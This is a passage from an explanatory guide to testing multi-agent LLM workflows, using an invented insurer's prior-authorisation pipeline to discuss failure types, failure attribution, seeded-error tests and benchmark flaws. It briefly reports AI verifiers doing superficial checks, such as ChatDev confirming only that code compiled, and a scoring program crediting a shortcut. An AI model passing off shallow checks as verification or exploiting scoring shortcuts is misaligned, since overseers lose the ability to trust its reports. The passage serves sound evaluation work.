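Both versions release 40 errors, at almost the same cost. Version B has the better drafter, but its verifier gain is only 0.8 points, compared with 6.6 in version A. If a new scanning program caused 100 more wrong drafts in each version and the rates in the table stayed the same, version A would release 40 more errors and version B would release 80 more.

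The table also shows where to spend money. Version B needs a better verifier, because 38 of its 40 released errors never reached a full review. In Version A, physicians missed 15 errors during their reviews, so giving them more time per file might help.

In version A, nobody reread the 825 files that contain the 25 unflagged errors, so the insurer can only estimate the number of such errors from random audits. An average wait of 1.5 days can include a few files that waited eight days, so the insurer should also count missed legal deadlines. The cost row uses the same price for every error, whereas UtilityBench sets a separate price for each question.

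### What usually goes wrong?

Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025) examined seven popular multi-agent systems in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* and found failure rates of 41% to 86.7%. Six experts read 150 logs without a fixed list of causes and identified 14 kinds of failure. Annotators applied these labels consistently, with an agreement score of 0.88 out of 1. A model then labelled all 1,642 logs, and the agreement score between its labels and the experts' was 0.77.

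About 44% of the failures came from the system's design, such as repeating finished steps or not noticing that the task was complete. Another 32% came from poor coordination, such as guessing instead of asking another agent for clarification. The remaining 24% were verification failures, in which the system stopped too early, checked too little or checked incorrectly.

Many verifiers did only superficial checks even when their prompts asked for thorough ones. ChatDev, a system that imitates a software company, wrote a chess program and confirmed that the code compiled, but never tested it against the rules of chess. Adding a check against the task's overall goal improved ChatDev's success by 15.6% without changing the model.

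Cemri and colleagues used models such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, so their percentages may not hold for current systems. Sorting failures by type is still useful because it can identify a weak component, such as a verifier, that can't be identified from overall scores alone. On the same programming tasks, a rival system, MetaGPT, had 60% to 68% fewer design and coordination failures than ChatDev but 1.56 times as many verification failures.

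### Which step caused the failure?

The insurer needs to know more than the type of failure to decide which component to fix. *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) defines a step in a failed run as decisive if the run succeeds when an investigator corrects that step and lets the run continue from there. If several steps qualify, the earliest one counts by convention.

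For the wrongly denied spinal fusion, the insurer could work backwards:

1. Give the drafter a correct summary of the records and rerun the later steps. If the recommendation is still wrong, look at the drafter and the criteria it received.
2. If the recommendation is now right, give the record reader a clean copy of the 14 sideways pages and let it write a new summary. If that fixes the denial, the faulty scan was decisive.
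3. If the new summary still leaves out the physiotherapy, correct the orchestrator's assignment to the record reader and try again.

Model outputs vary from run to run, so each test needs several repetitions. The earliest decisive step isn't always the best place for a repair. For example, a program that detects unreadable pages may cost much less than a better scanner.

Models can help find which agent or step caused a failure, but not very reliably. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (2026) describes the two usual scores. Agent accuracy is the share of failures for which a method identifies the right agent, and step accuracy is the share for which it identifies the right step. Step accuracy is stricter because one agent may act many times. In *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (2025), models were better at identifying the agent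 when they were given the whole log at once, and better at identifying the step when they were given it piece by piece.

Newer models still miss about half of the decisive steps. In *CatchBench*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) tested models on 126 failed runs. GPT-5.5 named the decisive step in 45.2% of them, and GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5 scored between 45.2% and 50.0% in repeated tests. Rahman and colleagues collected longer runs, and the best of six models found the first mistake in 26.8% of the failed programming runs and 32.3% of the failed computer runs.

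Rahman and colleagues trained Scout, a model with 4 billion parameters, on human labels, and it located mistakes better than much larger general models. When Scout picked the best of several attempts at each Terminal-Bench task, the success rate rose from 81.8% to 90.2%.

The most visible mistake is often the result of an earlier one. In the programming runs, a step was wrong 3.0% of the time after a correct step and 40.4% of the time after a wrong one. About 65% of the mistakes in agents' actions, such as invalid commands, followed from earlier mistakes. In about 43% of the failed runs, the researchers found no single turning point because the failure built up gradually. The insurer should allow "no single cause" as a finding, or its investigators will blame a component almost arbitrarily.

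### How often does a later stage fix or break an earlier one?

A stage repairs a case when it turns a wrong answer into a right one, and harms a case when it does the opposite. In *Traceability and Accountability in Role-Specialized Multi-Agent LLM Pipelines*, Barrak (2025) measured repairs and harms in a chain of three models. A planner proposed an answer, an executor saw that answer and solved the problem, and a critic could revise the result. Barrak tested eight arrangements of GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro on 673 multiple-choice questions about code, logic and school subjects, and compared each stage's answer with the correct one.

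| Model | Repaired / harmed as executor | Repaired / harmed as critic |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.27% / 0.25% | 2.66% / 0.25% |
| Claude Sonnet | 10.01% / 0.25% | 3.04% / 1.90% |
| GPT-4o | 2.28% / 1.33% | 5.20% / 0.89% |

Barrak describes these percentages as totals for all the experiments, but they match whole numbers of cases only on AGIEval, the set of school exam questions. For example, 10.01% is 79 of the 789 AGIEval cases that Claude handled as executor. The percentages also appear to be shares of all cases, not of the wrong answers that a stage received.

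The comparison between executors depends on whether repairs are divided by all inputs or only by the wrong ones. Across all inputs, Claude's repair rate is about eight times Gemini's, but Claude sometimes worked after GPT-4o, whose plans were wrong on 40.5% of the AGIEval questions, and Gemini never did. Based on the planners' average error rates, about 160 of Claude's 789 inputs were wrong, compared with about 75 of Gemini's. Claude therefore repaired roughly half of the errors it received and Gemini about one in seven, so Claude's repair rate on wrong inputs is closer to four times Gemini's.

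The insurer should divide repairs by the number of wrong inputs, and harm by the number of right inputs. In version A of the invented workflow, physicians repaired 6% of all files but 80% of the wrong files they reviewed. The 6% figure would fall if the drafter improved, even if the physicians worked just as well.

Barrak's method requires comparing each stage's output with a known correct answer, which is simple for multiple-choice questions but not for a summary of 240 pages. The chain also added little accuracy. Gemini alone answered 92.4% of the AGIEval questions correctly, and the best arrangement, with Gemini in all three roles, answered 93.5% correctly.

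### What is a fair comparison?

A small gain like that may come from extra computation rather than from dividing the work. *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (Tran and Kiela, 2026) compared single models with several multi-agent designs on questions that required combining several facts, with the same number of tokens for thinking. With only 100 tokens, too few for useful reasoning, a design in which two models debated averaged 37.0% and a single model 29.0%. With 500 tokens, the single model averaged 39.0% and the debate design 38.0%. At larger budgets, the single model was the best option or statistically tied with it.

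Tran and Kiela argue from theory that a message written from a set of documents can't contain more information about the right answer than the documents themselves. A model that made perfect use of all 240 pages would therefore do at least as well as a drafter that sees only a one-page summary. Real models don't use long documents perfectly, so a team may still do better on long or messy records. The insurer has to run the comparison on full-length files, because short test files would favour the single model.

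The software that connects the models also affects scores. *MASEval* (Emde, Rubinstein and colleagues, 2026) tested three mid-priced models in three software kits on three benchmarks, for 27 combinations. Changing the model moved scores by 14.2 percentage points on average, and changing the kit moved them by 12.4. On a set of travel tasks, Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 90.4 with one kit and 59.5 with another. GPT-5-mini did badly in a kit that required a tool call at every step. It misread an error message about a limit on questions and repeated the same call up to 23 times.

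A fair test of the insurer's workflow would compare it with several alternatives:

| Alternative | What the comparison tests |
|---|---|
| One model with all the records and the same token budget | Whether dividing the task helps |
| The workflow without its verifier | Whether the verifier adds anything |
| A fake verifier that fails the same share of files at random | Whether the verifier picks the right files, or any extra reviews would help |
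| A different verifier model | Whether the insurer chose the right verifier |
| The same models in another software kit | Whether the connecting software causes errors |

The insurer should test every alternative on the same cases, since one batch may be easier than another. It should also record outages separately, as MASEval does, because a crashed guideline database isn't the drafter's mistake, even though it still delays the patient's decision.

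Each case also needs several runs. Reid and colleagues distinguish capability, being able to succeed, from reliability, succeeding consistently. Suppose two workflows are each right 90% of the time over five runs. One fails on the same 10% of cases every time, so the insurer can look for a common cause. The other fails at random, so a patient's result depends partly on chance, and only 59% of cases come out right in all five runs (0.9⁵).

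Test cases also have to be as long as real ones. In *Is Your Long-Horizon Benchmark Really Deep?* (2026), the best of six models passed 88% of the segments it reached in each task, and the weakest passed 74%. The gap widened over six segments, with the best model completing 47% of runs and the weakest 16%.

### Do planted errors show what a checker will catch?

Real errors are rare and hard to find, so testers often plant known ones. The share of these seeded errors that a verifier or a person catches estimates how well they would catch real ones. Anthropic's experiment with dangerous commands tested people this way.

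In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and asked 11 AI systems to review them. The best system, GPT-5.5 with extended reasoning, caught 71 errors, and the worst caught 30. Together, the systems caught 93. The other seven were omissions, which Litvak made by deleting something from a paper, such as the statement that the researchers had reported all their measures. The insurer's missing physiotherapy notes are an error of this kind.

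Litvak didn't measure false alarms, and the more successful systems generally made more comments. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) measures false alarms by also giving the reviewer a clean copy of each paper. It spreads the errors over three other copies, at most four in each, because a real paper is unlikely to contain a dozen errors.

At the insurer, the audit team could delete the mention of the weak leg from a summary, change a date or substitute last year's guideline, and send the altered files through the normal queue with clean ones. Physicians should know that such tests happen, but not which files are tests. The test files should count towards the physicians' workload, and the letter program has to block them.

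The main weakness of seeded tests is that planted errors may not resemble real ones. In *Beyond Imitation* (2026), people judged that 34% of a sample of planted contradictions didn't fit the neighbouring sentences coherently. A checker could catch such errors by noticing the awkward writing, without understanding the mistake. Zhao and colleagues found an easier shortcut in one of their own data sources. Its builders always put the permission the agent needed at the top of the list, so a rule based only on order identified all 510 unnecessary permissions with no false alarms.

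Zhao and colleagues therefore accept planted errors as evidence only if they meet five conditions:

- The error matches a documented kind of failure.
- No simple rule can find it from traces left by the planting.
- The altered cases otherwise resemble the clean ones.
- The label doesn't depend on any of the methods under test.
- People confirm that it is a real error.

Neither of their own two sets of planted errors met all five, so they didn't use those sets as evidence about which methods work.

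A test's catch rate can also be misleading if its mix of errors differs from the mix in practice. Suppose the insurer's physicians catch 90% of wrong dates but only 20% of omissions. A test with equal numbers of each gives a catch rate of 55%. If 80% of real errors are omissions and the rest are wrong dates, the catch rate in practice is 34%. The insurer should report a separate rate for each type and use its random audits to estimate how common each type is.

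Testers can also check whether a result holds for natural errors. *More Rejective, Not More Discriminative* (2026) did this when comparing checking an agent's planned actions three at a time with checking them one at a time. As in the seeded test, checking three at a time caught more errors, by 9.7 and 7.1 percentage points in two samples with natural errors. But the samples had only 31 and 99 errors, and both results were compatible with no difference.

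### How many trials does a rare failure need?

Suppose a verifier catches all of 300 seeded errors. Its true miss rate could still be about 1%, because a verifier that misses 1% of errors has a 4.9% chance of catching 300 in a row (0.99³⁰⁰). With n trials and no misses, the highest miss rate p that is still plausible at 95% confidence comes from:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

For large n, p is approximately 3/n.

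| Errors tested, none missed | Miss rate could still be as high as |
|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

One miss in 300 raises the limit from 1.0% to about 1.6%.

Only wrong files count toward the verifier's miss rate. If the insurer tests 300 ordinary files and 3% are wrong, it has tested the verifier on just nine errors. Even if the verifier catches all nine, its miss rate could be as high as 28%. Seeded errors are useful because they supply enough wrong files.

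The trials also have to be independent. Suppose the audit team makes 300 test files by copying each of ten errors into 30 files. If the verifier always catches or always misses a given error, the test contains only ten independent trials, and the miss rate could be as high as 26%.

### When does an old test result stop counting?

A test result applies to one combination of models, prompts, tools and rules. In *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* (2026), changing only the prompt, to emphasise verification, raised the share of planted errors that two models caught from 12.1% to 22.2%.

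Some changes happen without the insurer's knowledge. Litvak notes that providers can point several of the model names in his test to a new version at any time, and that the two commercial reviewing tools don't show their versions. A newer version isn't necessarily better at a given job. Claude Opus 4.8 caught 52 of the errors in Litvak's test, while the older Opus 4.6 caught 59, although a gap of seven could be chance.

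Changing one component can also make an unchanged one less effective, as when the old verifier misses a stronger drafter's errors. The insurer should retest the whole workflow after every change to a model, prompt, scanning program or policy. It can rerun a fixed set of past failures to check that they haven't returned, and add new seeded errors each time so that nobody tunes the workflow to a familiar test.

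### What if the test itself is wrong?

Benchmarks have errors of their own. *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems* (2026) reports that one of its authors inspected 40 planted errors that had passed automatic checks, and judged 33 valid, five ambiguous and two not errors. A perfect reviewer would lose points for not reporting those two.

Scoring programs can penalise good work in other ways. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026) scores reviewers against 150 planted errors and counts a report of any other defect as a false alarm, even if the defect is real. Scoring programs can also give too much credit, as one did when it gave full marks to the matrix shortcut that Agent-as-a-Verifier exposed. Models that help write an answer key have an unfair advantage. In part of CatchBench, the key lists a permission as unnecessary only when two specific models agree that it is, so neither model can miss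 a listed permission.

Physicians' past decisions would make a poor answer key for the insurer, because a new workflow that found the physiotherapy notes would be marked wrong for disagreeing with the old denial. It would be safer to have two physicians each use the original records to decide every test case independently, with a third settling disagreements. Someone should reread the records before marking the workflow wrong, and should also reread a sample of cases where it matches the key, because the physicians and the models may have missed the same 14 pages.
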